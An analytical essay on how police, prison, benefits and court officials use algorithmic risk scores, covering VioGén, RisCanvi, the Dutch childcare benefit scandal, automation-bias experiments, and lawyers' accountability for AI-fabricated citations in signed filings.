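The line between checking and proposing is not always clear. If the Default Assistant marks all seven requirements as satisfied, it has in effect recommended judgment for the company. Its checklist also depends on a reading of the law that people chose in advance. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay (second-hand evidence), which would affect the business records that debt buyers rely on. If they adopt it, the assistant will keep marking requirements as satisfied on evidence those judges no longer accept unless someone rewrites its instructions.

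## How police, prison and benefits officials use scores and flags

In Spain, a police officer who takes a report of domestic violence has to rate the woman's risk before she leaves the station. A judge can adjourn a hearing, ask for more evidence and listen to the other side before ruling, but no opposing lawyer tests the officer's rating, and more women may be waiting. The officer also has less freedom than a judge to decide what follows, because each risk level comes with a fixed set of protective measures.

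### VioGén: from the interview to a risk level

The rating comes from VioGén, which the interior ministry launched in 2007 for women who report violence by a current or former male partner. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The current protocol, Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), tells officers to interview the woman and check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives, documents and the suspect. The officer, never the woman, then fills in a form, answering each question yes, no or not known. Officers have up to 72 hours to revise the form before the final version goes to court.

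*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes how the form becomes a score. Its 35 indicators include weapons, death threats, jealousy and the woman's intention to leave. Each "yes" adds a weighted number of points, and the total determines the risk level. In the version police used before 2019, a total of up to 21.886 meant low risk or less, and anything higher meant at least medium. One more "yes" could move a woman just below that threshold up a level.

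To set those weights, researchers followed 3,907 women who had reported violence in late 2015 to see which of them reported another attack by the end of April 2016. Experts then doubled the weight of most of the 13 indicators they considered critical for homicide. The developers chose the thresholds so that the tool would miss few repeat attacks and rate most serious cases medium or higher. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available to protect them.

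Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* claims that the system gives out only as many "extreme" ratings as resources allow, which is more than the evidence supports. Resources influenced where the developers set the cutoffs between risk levels, but according to the protocol, those cutoffs don't change while the system is in use. A woman's rating therefore isn't lowered by other women reporting violence in the same week.

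The score depends heavily on the interview. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her low risk, and seven weeks later he killed her. Police recorded that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Neighbours said police had not questioned them, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, The Star's reprint of a New York Times investigation. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly received a low rating because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell officers everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her rating rose to extreme and police guarded her around the clock.

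Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, and over 80% reported problems with the questionnaire. One had an anxiety attack while answering it. The women came from a survivors' network, so the percentage may not be the same for all women in the system, but the problems they described would affect any form that police fill in soon after an assault.

### What each level brings

The table combines the protocol's main measures with figures for August 31, 2026, from Baena's *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados* (2026).

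| Level | Active cases | Main measures | Next assessment within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,016 | 24-hour contact number, safety advice, calls or visits | 60 days, or 90 without court measures |
| Medium | 16,355 | Occasional patrols near home, work and the children's school | 30 days |
| High | 1,157 | Frequent checks on the suspect's movements, request for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | 21 | Constant protection in person | 72 hours |

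Police must provide at least the measures for the assigned risk level, so an officer who raises a woman's level from low to medium also commits colleagues to patrols. Police can add other measures, but staffing limits what they can add. Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026) reports that, according to the Madrid region, each protection officer there looks after about 100 women on average.

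Unlike a bail score, a VioGén rating has practical consequences as soon as the officer accepts it.

### The file that reaches the judge

Police must also include VioGén's report in the file for the judge and prosecutor. The report gives the answer to every question and the resulting risk level. If the answers suggest a risk of homicide, danger to children or a man with earlier victims, the system adds a warning. For possible homicides and danger to children, it also recommends a further assessment. When police later reassess a woman, they send the new result to the court only if her risk level has gone up.

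The judge is supposed to check the police assessment, but can't do so independently if relying on the same score. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly.

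Other judges have granted protection despite a low rating. Hemid received a restraining order within days, but her husband largely ignored it. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, the lawyer treated the rating, which was meant for allocating police protection, as a reason not to ask for any, saying that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score".

Sanz Gallardo argues in *AI that suggests solutions* that a category such as "low risk" influences how a judge reads the rest of the file, especially when the judge can't examine the formula behind it. Seeing the individual answers helps, because the judge can tell when an officer entered "not known" for an important question. But the answers don't show how much each one counted, or what an officer would have learned by interviewing a neighbour.

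### Where the 95% comes from

Police keep the risk level VioGén assigns in about 95% of cases. Sanz Gallardo credits this figure to the Eticas audit, as does The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022), which adds that the audit had limited data. Eticas took the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona and did not measure it itself. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to a study from that year. A Jorge Zurita Bayona is listed as a collaborator on *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book about the system by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas. Two of these three helped to develop or study VioGén for the ministry.

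Spanish officials gave the New York Times the same figure in 2024. They may have made a new count or repeated the old one. Either way, the figure comes from people close to the system, not from an outside audit. The 2014 source also predates the current questionnaire and protocol.

The 95% figure refers to cases, though Eticas at one point describes it as 95% of officers. A few officers could account for most of the changes. More importantly, officers are allowed to raise a rating but not lower it, so the 5% contains only increases. An officer who thinks a rating is too high has no way to record that. The agreement rate also can't show how many of the other ratings officers examined and found right.

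### What 98 homicides can show

By the time of the 2024 investigation, 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. The ministry would not disclose their ratings, so The New York Times used reports from a judicial agency that gave ratings for 98 women who were later killed. It found that 55 of them had been rated negligible or low risk.

Some later accounts, including Sanz Gallardo's, present the 55 as a share of all 247 deaths, which would be 22%. The correct share is 56%, because it should include only the cases with a known rating. The mistake makes VioGén look better than the investigation found it to be.

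Even the correct share doesn't show how accurate the tool is, because most women in the system have low ratings. According to Eticas' figures, between 87% and 94% of active cases were at the two lowest levels from 2015 to 2021. If the ratings were unrelated to the risk of homicide, one would expect about 85 to 92 of the 98 women to come from those levels. Only 55 did, so women with higher ratings were killed at a higher rate than women with lower ones.

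That comparison suggests the ratings carry some information, but it is rough. The 98 cases cover a longer period and may not be typical of all 247. Ratings can also fall after months without an incident, so women assessed soon after an attack may have higher ratings than the average active case. Protection distorts the comparison in the other direction, because if patrols save some of the women rated high, the tool will seem to have missed a larger share of the deaths.

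The ministry objects that some women died more than a year after their first assessment and that others were killed by a different partner. These are fair reasons not to count every death as a failed prediction. But neither applies to a case like Escarraman's, where she was killed a month after the assessment and the suspect was the same man.

Repeat attacks are a better test of the ratings than homicides, because they are far more common. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. The rate is higher for the higher rating, as it should be, but 14% is high for a group that mostly gets calls and advice. A proper test would compare the rates at all five levels and allow for the protection each woman received. It would also have to count women with high ratings who were never attacked again, since lists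 of deaths leave them out.

The same problem arose in October 2026, when the Madrid region asked for an urgent review of VioGén. Partners or former partners had killed eight women in the region in 2025. Four of the women were in the system, all with low ratings, and a regional minister concluded that its algorithms "don't work". But about 83% of active cases nationally are rated low, so four women chosen at random from all active cases would all have low ratings nearly half the time. Four deaths are too few to judge the algorithm, though they are a good reason to examine the women's files.

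### VioGén 2

The ministry announced a reformed system, VioGén 2, in January 2025. Officers must enter more information, agencies can share it more easily, and some women receive personal protection plans, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The software can no longer rate a woman as having no appreciable risk. According to the protocol, some women with that rating later suffered serious attacks, which seemed to contradict it.

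The lowest level is now "low", which covers many women who would previously have been rated one level below it. The change removes a misleading label but doesn't by itself make the predictions more accurate. It also complicates comparisons over time, since a rise in the share of victims rated low could simply mean that the old bottom category has disappeared.

According to the protocol, VioGén 2 does not use machine learning or adjust its own criteria. People derived much of the formula from past cases, but it stays the same until they change it. The protocol also describes the officer as making the final decision, although the officer can't lower the risk level.

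People commenting on the reform have praised it but said little about accuracy. Belén Crego, the ministry official responsible for VioGén, called the change "very positive" because it makes cases faster to manage, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026). A prosecutor specialising in violence against women called it a "good" tool in Bolaños (2026), *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*. Neither comment shows whether women rated low are now less likely to be attacked.

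A team at Miguel Hernández University in Elche has a contract to test how well each indicator predicts violence, recalibrate the system and find out whether machine learning would improve it. Its director, Fernando Miró, said in El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) that the ministry's one fixed condition was that an algorithm can't decide alone. The ministry has resisted some outside scrutiny. *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to release records of technical faults in both versions of the system.

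In December 2026, the interior minister announced another risk model, which will include assaults during pregnancy, economic control, digital harassment, cruelty to pets and attempted strangulation as risk factors. Escarraman had reported being choked ten years earlier. Ministry sources told RTVE that the model was still in development (*Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*, 2026). Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that it follows a study of dozens of killings and attempted killings, and that the next government will have to introduce it.

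### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Prison staff have more time with the people they assess. Catalonia, which runs its own prisons, has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Psychologists, social workers, educators and other treatment staff fill in a short form with ten items or a full one with 43. The software rates the prisoner's risk of several outcomes, including violent reoffending, violence in prison, self-harm and failure to return from leave. Staff normally repeat the assessment every six months.

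Staff can change the result, but the Catalan authorities say staff disagree with it in only about 3% of cases. That is even lower than the rate at which Spanish police change VioGén levels, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the tools have different rules and prison staff already know the person they are scoring. Prison staff also use their own judgement when answering the tool's questions, so they may have less reason to disagree with the result.

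When a prisoner becomes eligible for parole, the prison's treatment board sends a report to a judge, who makes the decision. The report includes the prisoner's RisCanvi score and the staff's account of the prisoner's behaviour, treatment and family support. If a high score made the staff more cautious, a judge who treats the score and the staff's opinion as two separate warnings is counting the same evidence twice.

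Eticas published an audit of RisCanvi in 2024, again without access to the system's internal data. The audit concluded that the tool was unreliable and potentially unfair to prisoners. Researchers who have studied RisCanvi with prison data defend it, arguing that people with higher ratings do reoffend more often. Both sides could be partly right, because a tool can separate large groups by risk and still give a poor explanation of why one prisoner is rated high. The prisoner needs that explanation to contest the rating or bring it down.

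### When supervision officers override

Changing more scores would not necessarily help. Thomas Cohen and colleagues studied this in 2016 among US federal probation officers, who supervise people released from prison and people sentenced to probation. A risk tool's classification affected how closely the officers supervised someone, but they could override it.

Nearly all the overrides moved people to a higher level, often because of a sexual offence. Those people reoffended at rates closer to those expected at the tool's original level than at the officers' revised one, so the overrides usually made the classification less accurate as a prediction. Similarly, in the bail study, most judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it would have.

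A justified override may look needless because closer supervision prevented an offence. An officer may also care more about how serious a new offence would be than about how likely it is. A person with a 5% risk of a grave offence could reasonably get more attention than someone with a 30% risk of a minor one. But if officers record that concern as a higher probability of reoffending, later readers of the file will misunderstand it.

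VioGén's rules have the same upward tendency. That tendency is easier to defend when it gives a frightened woman more protection than when it places more restrictions on a former prisoner. But each unnecessary increase uses patrols that another woman may need.

### Choosing whom to investigate

Benefits agencies often use scores at an earlier stage, to choose which files an official will examine. In the best-known case, the Dutch tax authority began using a model in 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit, which covers part of what parents pay for childcare. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had found to be correct or incorrect. Officials reviewed the new applications with the highest scores.

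When the model flagged a file as high-risk, officials at the Dutch tax authority were not told why, according to Amnesty International's 2021 account. They therefore had to search the whole file for something wrong. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

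Officials often stopped payments during a review, and parents who could not document a small part of their costs sometimes had to repay the whole year's benefit. Some owed tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model was only one cause of the harm. A separate anti-fraud team investigated whole groups of parents who used particular childcare agencies, and parents faced harsh repayments because of how officials and courts interpreted the law. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent parents into this process, but it would not have made the process fair. Australia's Robodebt scheme, often discussed alongside this case, averaged income using a fixed rule, not a pattern learned from data.

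Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was still using a machine-learning model in 2025 to flag requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. People can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and staff review the requests with the highest predicted risk of fraud. An internal analysis from 2024 found that the model's selections differed by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department defended the model mainly by saying that a member of staff always makes the final decision.

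That defence applies only to people the model has already selected. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 requests, and 2% of each group's requests are fraudulent. The model flags 1,000 requests from the first group and 500 from the second. Even if staff then decide every flagged case correctly, twice as many people in the first group will have waited for a review, and clearing the innocent ones doesn't undo the delay or the imbalance.

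### The files nobody opens

When a model doesn't flag a file, no official decides whether to investigate it. In another invented example, an agency receives 100,000 applications, of which 2,000 contain a serious error. Its model flags 5,000 applications, including 800 of those with errors. Officials review the 5,000 and may overrule the model on any of them, but they don't consider the other 95,000, which include the remaining 1,200 with serious errors.

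Officials can therefore override the system only by dismissing a flag, because they never see the files it didn't flag. An agreement rate for this agency would cover only the 5,000 flagged files.

The data used to train the next model has the same gap, much as bail tools are trained only on defendants whom judges released. If the first model never flags a type of error, that error will seem not to exist, and a group it flags often will build up a longer record of mistakes.

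The agency could find some of the errors it misses by having officials review a random sample of unflagged files, much as lawyers sample the documents their software did not select. In this example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 13 files with errors, enough to show that the model misses many but not to measure precisely how many. The agency would also be reviewing some people it had no reason to suspect, so it would need to keep paying them while it checked.

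## Why people accept or overrule a machine's recommendation

VioGén's 95% agreement rate would look the same whether officers checked every rating or hardly any.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

Suppose an official decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases with a tool that is wrong in 100 of them. The official follows the tool in 950 cases and overrides it in 50. If the tool was wrong in all 50 of those cases, 50 errors remain. If the overrides are random, about five correct a mistake and the other 45 turn right answers into wrong ones. That leaves about 140 errors (95 + 45), compared with 100 if the official had always followed the tool.

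| | Overrides all hit wrong recommendations | Overrides fall at random |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Errors remaining | 50 | 140 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 of 900 | 45 of 900 |

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) call the third row undercorrection and the fourth overcorrection. Both are more informative than the agreement rate, but undercorrection can make a tool's influence look worse than it is. In the first column, the official accepted 50 wrong recommendations, but might have decided 20 of those cases wrongly without any tool. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation in a case the person would have decided correctly alone, so it would account for only the other 30.

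Counting cases of over-reliance requires knowing the right answer, the recommendation, and what the person would have decided without it. Researchers can learn the last by asking people to answer before they see the recommendation. They can also randomly assign some people to work without the tool and compare the two groups on cases where the tool is wrong, but this gives the tool's average effect and doesn't identify the individual decisions it changed. Agencies rarely collect such data, and in bail cases even the right answer is unknown for everyone the judge jailed.

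*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, defines "algorithmic sensitivity" as whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. This measures the tool's influence without requiring anyone to know which decisions were right. An agreement rate doesn't measure influence, because people often agree with recommendations they haven't seen, as the Dane County judge did in about 70% of cases.

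### Accepting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested for it in 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a checklist showing which of the five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10 that was said to come from either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw an exercise with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks.

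When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 for those who thought it came from an AI, a difference of 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague figure. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. The estimate for the lenient version is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the harsh version, although a test combining both versions supported a real difference between the two effects.

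Megalokonomou argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the marker's ability only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions. The experiment also had no group that marked the work without a suggested score, so it measured the effect of the label, not over-reliance as a whole. None of the participants took part as a legal professional. But if judges and officials respond the same way, the errors they miss will tend to be the ones that put someone in jail or stop a benefit.

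Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or draft to pull later judgements towards it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) contrasts this experiment with using a prediction tool. The wheel gave no information about the United Nations, but a tool's estimate usually contains some information about the case, so moving towards it can be sensible.

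Collins applies this argument to two experiments that Charvi Rastogi and colleagues published in 2022. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI that the researchers described as 85% accurate. In the first experiment, the researchers had reversed some of the AI's predictions, lowering its accuracy to 58%. Workers with 25 seconds per student disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than those with 10 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time weakens anchoring, but Collins objects that the workers had good reason to believe the AI was 85% accurate. In the second experiment, whatever made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

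Moving towards a score can also improve a person's predictions. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024), Portela, Castillo and colleagues asked people to estimate the risk of violent reoffending in 11 cases based on Catalan prison records. Most participants then saw a prediction from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their answer. The participants included 541 online workers, 25 data scientists and 43 people with expertise in prisons or criminology. Thirty-nine of those 43 were professionals recruited through the Catalan justice department. None of the groups was made up of judges.

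In the main comparison, the prison and criminology experts revised 37% of their estimates and the data scientists revised 13%. Across both groups, the average AUC, which measures how well participants ranked people by risk, rose from 0.64 to 0.71. The groups were small, and few of the individual comparisons were statistically significant. As the session went on, the estimates participants made before seeing the tool's prediction also moved closer to it. They seem to have learned how the tool tends to predict, which is one of the responses Raji and Liu worry about in trials that show a judge scores in only some cases.

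### Accepting what fits

People may also accept advice selectively, when it matches what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands with predictions of teachers' performance. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, so the experiment showed no automation bias. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm.

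Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants and did not find this pattern. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, which they suspect had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the pattern may also be weaker among people who make such decisions for a living.

In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave 340 judges a sentencing case, varying whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively well off and whether the judge received risk assessment information. The information made the judges less likely to imprison the better-off defendant and more likely to imprison the poorer one. All the judges had experience of criminal sentencing, which makes this some of the most relevant evidence on the subject, although the case was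 hypothetical.

Judges can accept recommendations selectively without this showing in their agreement rates. A judge could follow 75% of recommendations for poor defendants and 75% for affluent ones, but accept mostly harsh recommendations for the poor and mostly lenient ones for the affluent.

### Trusting oneself too much

People can also lose the benefit of a good tool by giving it too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, even though the two can overlap. If a radiologist's judgment and an AI's prediction both rest on the same shadow on a scan, the second opinion adds less than it seems to.

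A fact-checking experiment in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, helps explain why people give a tool's recommendations too little weight. Participants also responded too little to AI predictions, and a major reason was that they overestimated their own accuracy. Yet they made less effort when the AI was confident. So a person can check a case less carefully because a tool is available and still give the tool too little weight.

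Earlier experiments showed that people discount an algorithm's forecasts after watching it make a mistake, even when it still does better than the human alternative. This may explain why some people ignore good advice. A judge who sees a released defendant reoffend has usually learned very little about the tool, since some low-risk people do reoffend.

Collins cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Creative tasks were an exception. The review covers much more than law, but the pattern fits the bail study in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

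### Effort and blame

Overruling a recommendation often takes more work than accepting it. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of that extra work on 2,784 online workers, none of them recruited as legal professionals. The workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to enter the right ones.

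The workers with the extra task made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for the workers' characteristics. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. Attitudes to AI mattered more, as sceptical workers missed fewer of its errors and were more accurate overall.

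An agency that asks officials for written reasons only when they override a tool should expect fewer overrides, because overriding then takes more work than accepting. Beck and colleagues give no reason to assume its decisions will get worse, since that depends on which overrides the extra work discourages. Asking for a short reason whether officials accept or override would remove the imbalance, though officials in a hurry might paste the same sentence each time.

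Fear of blame can also make an official unwilling to overrule a recommendation. If a judge releases someone whom the tool recommended detaining and that person commits a serious crime, the file shows that the judge ignored a warning. If the tool recommended release, the judge can cite that recommendation in their defense. Albright argues that lenient recommendations protect bail judges from blame in this way, which would help explain why the recommendations affect bail decisions. The elected judges who followed more detention recommendations shortly before a vote also seem to have been worried about blame.

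The public may be more forgiving than judges expect. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) ran two survey experiments in which Americans read about a judge who followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. Neither choice generally increased blame. But a survey differs from an election, where a judge has to worry that an opponent will advertise one notorious case.

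*Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly and consider more information, which reduces automation bias. It suggests giving decision-makers direct contact with the people their decisions affect. The effect of accountability probably depends on what people expect to answer for. Someone who has to explain their reasoning has a motive to check the recommendation, while someone who will be blamed only for one kind of bad outcome has a motive to choose whatever avoids it.

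### Judges who override and police who agree

How often people overrule a machine's recommendation doesn't show whether they rely on it too much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, citing frequent overrides and Virginia, where the scores' influence seemed to fade. Judges who override often can still accept the wrong recommendations. Critics of police tools conclude that officers rubber-stamp VioGén's ratings because officers accept 95% of them, but officers can agree that often because the ratings are nearly always reasonable.

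High agreement is easier to reach when most cases get the same rating, which may explain part of the 95% agreement between police and VioGén. About 83% of active VioGén cases are at the low level, and most of the others are at medium. Two people who assigned levels at random in those proportions would agree about 70% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the 95% comes from an older version of the system with different levels.

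VioGén's rule against lowering a rating probably matters more. Suppose officers disagree with 10% of ratings and think half of those are too high and half too low. They could change only the ones they thought too low, so the records would show 95% agreement instead of 90%. The recorded rate could be higher still if the patrols required at higher levels make officers reluctant to raise a rating.

Catalan prison staff are allowed to change RisCanvi's result, but they disagree with it in only about 3% of cases. In Portela and colleagues' study, by contrast, prison and criminology experts kept their own first estimate in 63% of cases after seeing the tool's. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 63% will include some first estimates that already matched the tool's. But the study's participants had committed to an answer before they saw the score, which may have made it easier to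 disagree. Unlike staff using RisCanvi at work, they also didn't have to persuade colleagues or assess the prisoner again in six months.

The tools also differ in how closely their output matches the decision. VioGén estimates how much danger the woman is in, which is also what the officer has to judge. A judge receives an estimate of risk but has to decide on bail or a sentence, and may show a young defendant mercy while fully accepting a high score. This would be recorded as an override, so frequent overrides by judges may not mean that they check the scores more carefully than police do.

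The evidence on how time pressure affects reliance on AI is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found both automation bias and anchoring, and people relied more on the AI under time pressure. Such pressure is probably greater in a police station than in a courtroom. People with more professional experience relied on the AI less, but according to the study, they may also reject accurate advice.

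People sometimes overrule a tool even under pressure to follow it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff at a child-welfare hotline, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. They were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. Because these officials were making real decisions, the result is good evidence that people outside a courtroom can notice a tool's mistakes. They may have noticed because the calls gave them information the tool lacked.

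Status may increase or decrease a judge's reliance on a machine's recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that public visibility could protect judges from automation bias, since social accountability has reduced it in other settings. But the behaviour of the elected judges suggests that visibility can also increase reliance. Judges also vary widely in how closely they follow risk tools, and follow them inconsistently for different types of defendants, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of an interview study.

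VioGén's rules and the type of output seem to explain more of the contrast than time or status. Spain could test this by having officers in a random sample of cases write down their own rating before seeing VioGén's. The higher rating could apply, so that no woman in the sample would lose protection. Comparing the two ratings would show how often officers really disagree with VioGén, and later reports of violence would suggest which disagreements were justified.

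### What design can change

Some judges who use language models decide the case before they ask for a draft, so that the draft can't influence their decision. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) tested the same idea with risk scores. Laypeople predicted whether offenders would be rearrested, and some had to make a provisional prediction before they saw the tool's. The participants did not anchor on the tool's predictions, so there was little anchoring for this step to prevent. But they assessed most cases in under ten seconds, so the experiment is a poor model of how a judge reads a file.

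In Portela and colleagues' study, participants gave their own answer before seeing the score, and their average accuracy improved after they saw it. No group saw the score first, so the improvement can't be credited to the order. Answering first is useful even if it doesn't change decisions, because it records what the person thought without the tool. An agency that later learns the right answer can use that record to count over-reliance directly. Answering first takes more time, because the official has to form an opinion in every case.

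Giving people evidence they can check seems more promising. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers caught 82% of errors in which the AI had misspelled a number and about 77% of those in which it had taken a number from the wrong year or category. They could find both kinds by comparing the AI's figure with the table on the screen. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions count. Different tables contained different errors, so some of this gap may come from differences between the tables.

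The Default Assistant, which links to the case file, raised students' accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points across the requirements. But links help people much less if they have misunderstood what the law requires, just as the emissions table did little to help workers who had misunderstood the rules.

Explanations are riskier, because a person may find one convincing without being able to test it. Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct. An explanation is safer when it points to something the person can check, such as a page in the file. Showing the tool's confidence is not a simple solution either. In the second of Rastogi and colleagues' experiments, some workers saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low and got more time when it was low, but their overall accuracy was about the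 same as with other forms of AI help. Showing confidence can also reduce checking, as it did for the fact-checkers who made less effort when the AI was confident.

Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. Monash Business School quotes Megalokonomou as saying, "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". Her team is developing a course that shows teachers when their judgement is likely to fail, but has not yet reported results. In the experiment with Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect even on those who were more confident with technology, as well as on those who were younger or more educated, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

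*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets changed their answers less often after receiving advice. They responded mainly to signs that the advice was reliable, such as error rates and testing, and cared less about whether it came from a person or an AI. Their training may be the reason, but the study did not test this, and people who choose a military academy differ from the public in other ways.

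Lawyers may learn more from encountering an error than from hearing about one. In a survey of 380 Indian law students reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked citations more often. But the students reported their own habits, and careful students are more likely to notice a fabricated citation. A court or agency could test the idea by planting wrong recommendations in closed practice cases and giving feedback to a randomly chosen half of its staff. If the feedback works, that half should accept fewer wrong recommendations in the next set of cases without rejecting more correct ones.

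## Who answers for a machine's error in a signed document

When nobody catches a machine's mistake, it ends up in a brief, a court order or a police file with somebody's name on it. Courts have mostly dealt with these mistakes by applying old rules about signatures, which they enforce often and strictly against lawyers. Judges answer for them in other ways, and the companies that sell the software have so far answered for very little.

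### What a lawyer certifies by signing

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11(b) that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as the lawyer knows after a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who signs without checking can therefore break the rule without lying. When Oklahoma's highest criminal court adopted its own rule, a judge likewise wrote that anyone who signs certifies that every citation is correct and every quotation accurate (Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule*).

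The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing professional duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form. The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand what their tool can and can't do, and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. The duty of candour forbids them to make false statements of law to a court and requires them to correct any they have made. The duty of supervision requires the lawyers who run a firm to set a policy on AI and make sure staff know how to follow it.

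The High Court of England and Wales took much the same position in Ayinde (2025), which dealt with two cases. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man against a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities a solicitor relied on did not exist. The client had done the research, partly with AI, and the solicitor had trusted it. The court held that lawyers who rely on someone else's research have the same duty to check it as lawyers who use AI themselves. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps, and warned that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had. The barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, but the court referred her to her regulator instead.

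### Sanctions since Mata v. Avianca

A signature was central to the first famous case, Mata v. Avianca (2023). A New York lawyer researched a brief with ChatGPT, but he was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. ChatGPT had invented several of them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total, largely because they kept defending the cases after the court had asked to see them.

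National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* reports more than 2,046 recorded filings with erroneous authorities worldwide, 1,397 of them in the United States. Demir counts 2,203 court matters. Both figures exclude false citations that nobody noticed.

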